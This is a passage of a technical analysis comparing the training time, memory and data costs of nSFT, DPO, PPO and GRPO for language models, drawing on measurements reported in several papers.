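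*Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* presents lower memory use as an advantage of nSFT, its method for turning a model's mistakes into new questions. nSFT needs only one model in memory, but DPO also needs only one if the reference model's log-probabilities are computed in advance and stored.

The best-scoring version of nSFT also has a per-token KL penalty, which requires a second model as a reference. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one in the answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, storing the reference model's probabilities for 5 million answer tokens would take 320 GB at two bytes per probability, so keeping the reference model in memory is probably easier.

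### Measured times for DPO and PPO

Ivison and colleagues report how long their 13-billion-parameter models took to train on Google's TPU chips, though they did not set out to compare the methods' computation. DPO on about 60,000 pairs took 9 hours. PPO took three days, apparently including about 10 hours for the reward model. That is eight times as long as DPO, and PPO's average score across five datasets was 0.7 points higher. The gap in total chip time may be larger, because some of their runs used half as many chips and they don't report how many DPO used.

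Sampling took more than 95% of PPO's time, and the remaining time fits the count reasonably well. In the units of the first table, three epochs of DPO come to 120 and PPO's work other than sampling comes to 45. DPO took 9 hours, so if both ran on the same hardware, that part of PPO should have taken about 3.4 hours, and 5% of the 60-hour PPO run is 3 hours. For the reward model, the count predicts about 2 hours, but training took 10, so hardware and software settings can matter as much as the number of tokens.

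Sampling was so slow partly because the trainer generated only 64 answers at a time. With 512 at a time, PPO took 12 hours instead of 60. But the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, apparently because the later answers in each batch were slightly off-policy.

The nSFT paper plots training time and memory for SFT, PPO and three kinds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as input. The axes go up to about one hour and 80 GB. The runs were short because the datasets were small, so even halving the training time would save less than an hour. The memory axis stops below the 112 GB in the table, probably because the developers used software that splits a model's training state across several GPUs.

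### Measured times for GRPO

In most measurements of GRPO, sampling also takes about half of the training time or more. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with sampling time growing in proportion to the number of answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) reports that sampling took 49% of the time in the first 60 steps of GRPO on Qwen3-32B, or 58% with longer answers. The prompt and answer lengths came from traffic on a commercial server, so they may not match those of reasoning tasks.

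Sampling takes a larger share of training time when answers are long. In *History Rhymes* (2025), with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, sampling took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. The training step can't start until the longest answer in the batch is complete, so many GPUs sit idle after finishing shorter ones. *SortedRL* reports a share of 70% with the same 16,000-token limit, which suggests that the share also depends on the model and software.

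These shares give a rough check on the first table's assumption that sampling is slow. Sampling is 20% of GRPO's arithmetic in the example. If sampling takes 50% of the time, each sampled token takes as long as 4 tokens in a forward pass. If sampling takes 91% of the time, each sampled token takes as long as about 40.

The share of time spent generating and verifying attempts also depends on how often the trainer reuses each batch. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) used GRPO-style methods to train a model to write mathematical proofs that a program can verify. Generating and verifying 512 attempts took about 120 seconds, and each training pass over them took about 70 seconds. The share was therefore 63% with one pass and 36% with three.

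Sampling more answers doesn't always make training much slower. *QLPO* (2026) describes a method that samples 16 answers per prompt and trains on a subset of them. Across five models, training took between 8.4% less and 16.3% more time than GRPO with eight answers per prompt. The increase was small partly because the method gradually shortens the model's answers.

### Costs outside the training run

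Training times don't include data preparation. For nSFT, GPT-4 has to check the model's description of every image and write the new questions. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* used 10,000 images from each of two captioning datasets, which took about 10,000 GPT-4 requests per dataset.

This work can make the method with the cheaper training run more expensive overall. The table below uses the GPT-4o and GPU prices that Raghavendra and colleagues reported, and it assumes a written correction costs the same as an SFT example. DPO's training cost is SFT's multiplied by 40/15, the ratio of DPO's total to SFT's in the first table.

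| Cost for 10,000 prompts | SFT with corrections | DPO with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data | $23.00 | $11.00 |
| Training | $1.75 | $4.67 |
| Total | $24.75 | $15.67 |

DPO's total excludes the computation needed to generate the two answers that GPT-4o compares. Labelling pairs by the size of the model that wrote each answer, as in the delta-learning experiments, would remove the need for a judge and reduce DPO's computation further.

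SFT with corrections becomes the cheaper method for larger models, because the price of a correction stays the same while the cost of training grows. With these prices, the change happens once training costs more than about four times as much per example. If training cost rises in proportion to a model's size, a model with 8 billion parameters would be below that point and one with 70 billion well above it.

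Searching for good settings can also take longer than the final run. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates in pilot experiments. If each of the nine combinations took the full 9 hours, the search would take 81 hours, longer than their three-day PPO run. Earlier work had already recommended the settings that performed best, so a developer who started from published values might avoid most of this search.

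PPO has more settings to search, and each trial is slower. Ivison and colleagues tried four strengths of the KL penalty, several batch sizes and up to three epochs. Four full runs at 60 hours each would take ten days. Training for more than one epoch didn't improve the results and sometimes made the model collapse, which wastes the run.
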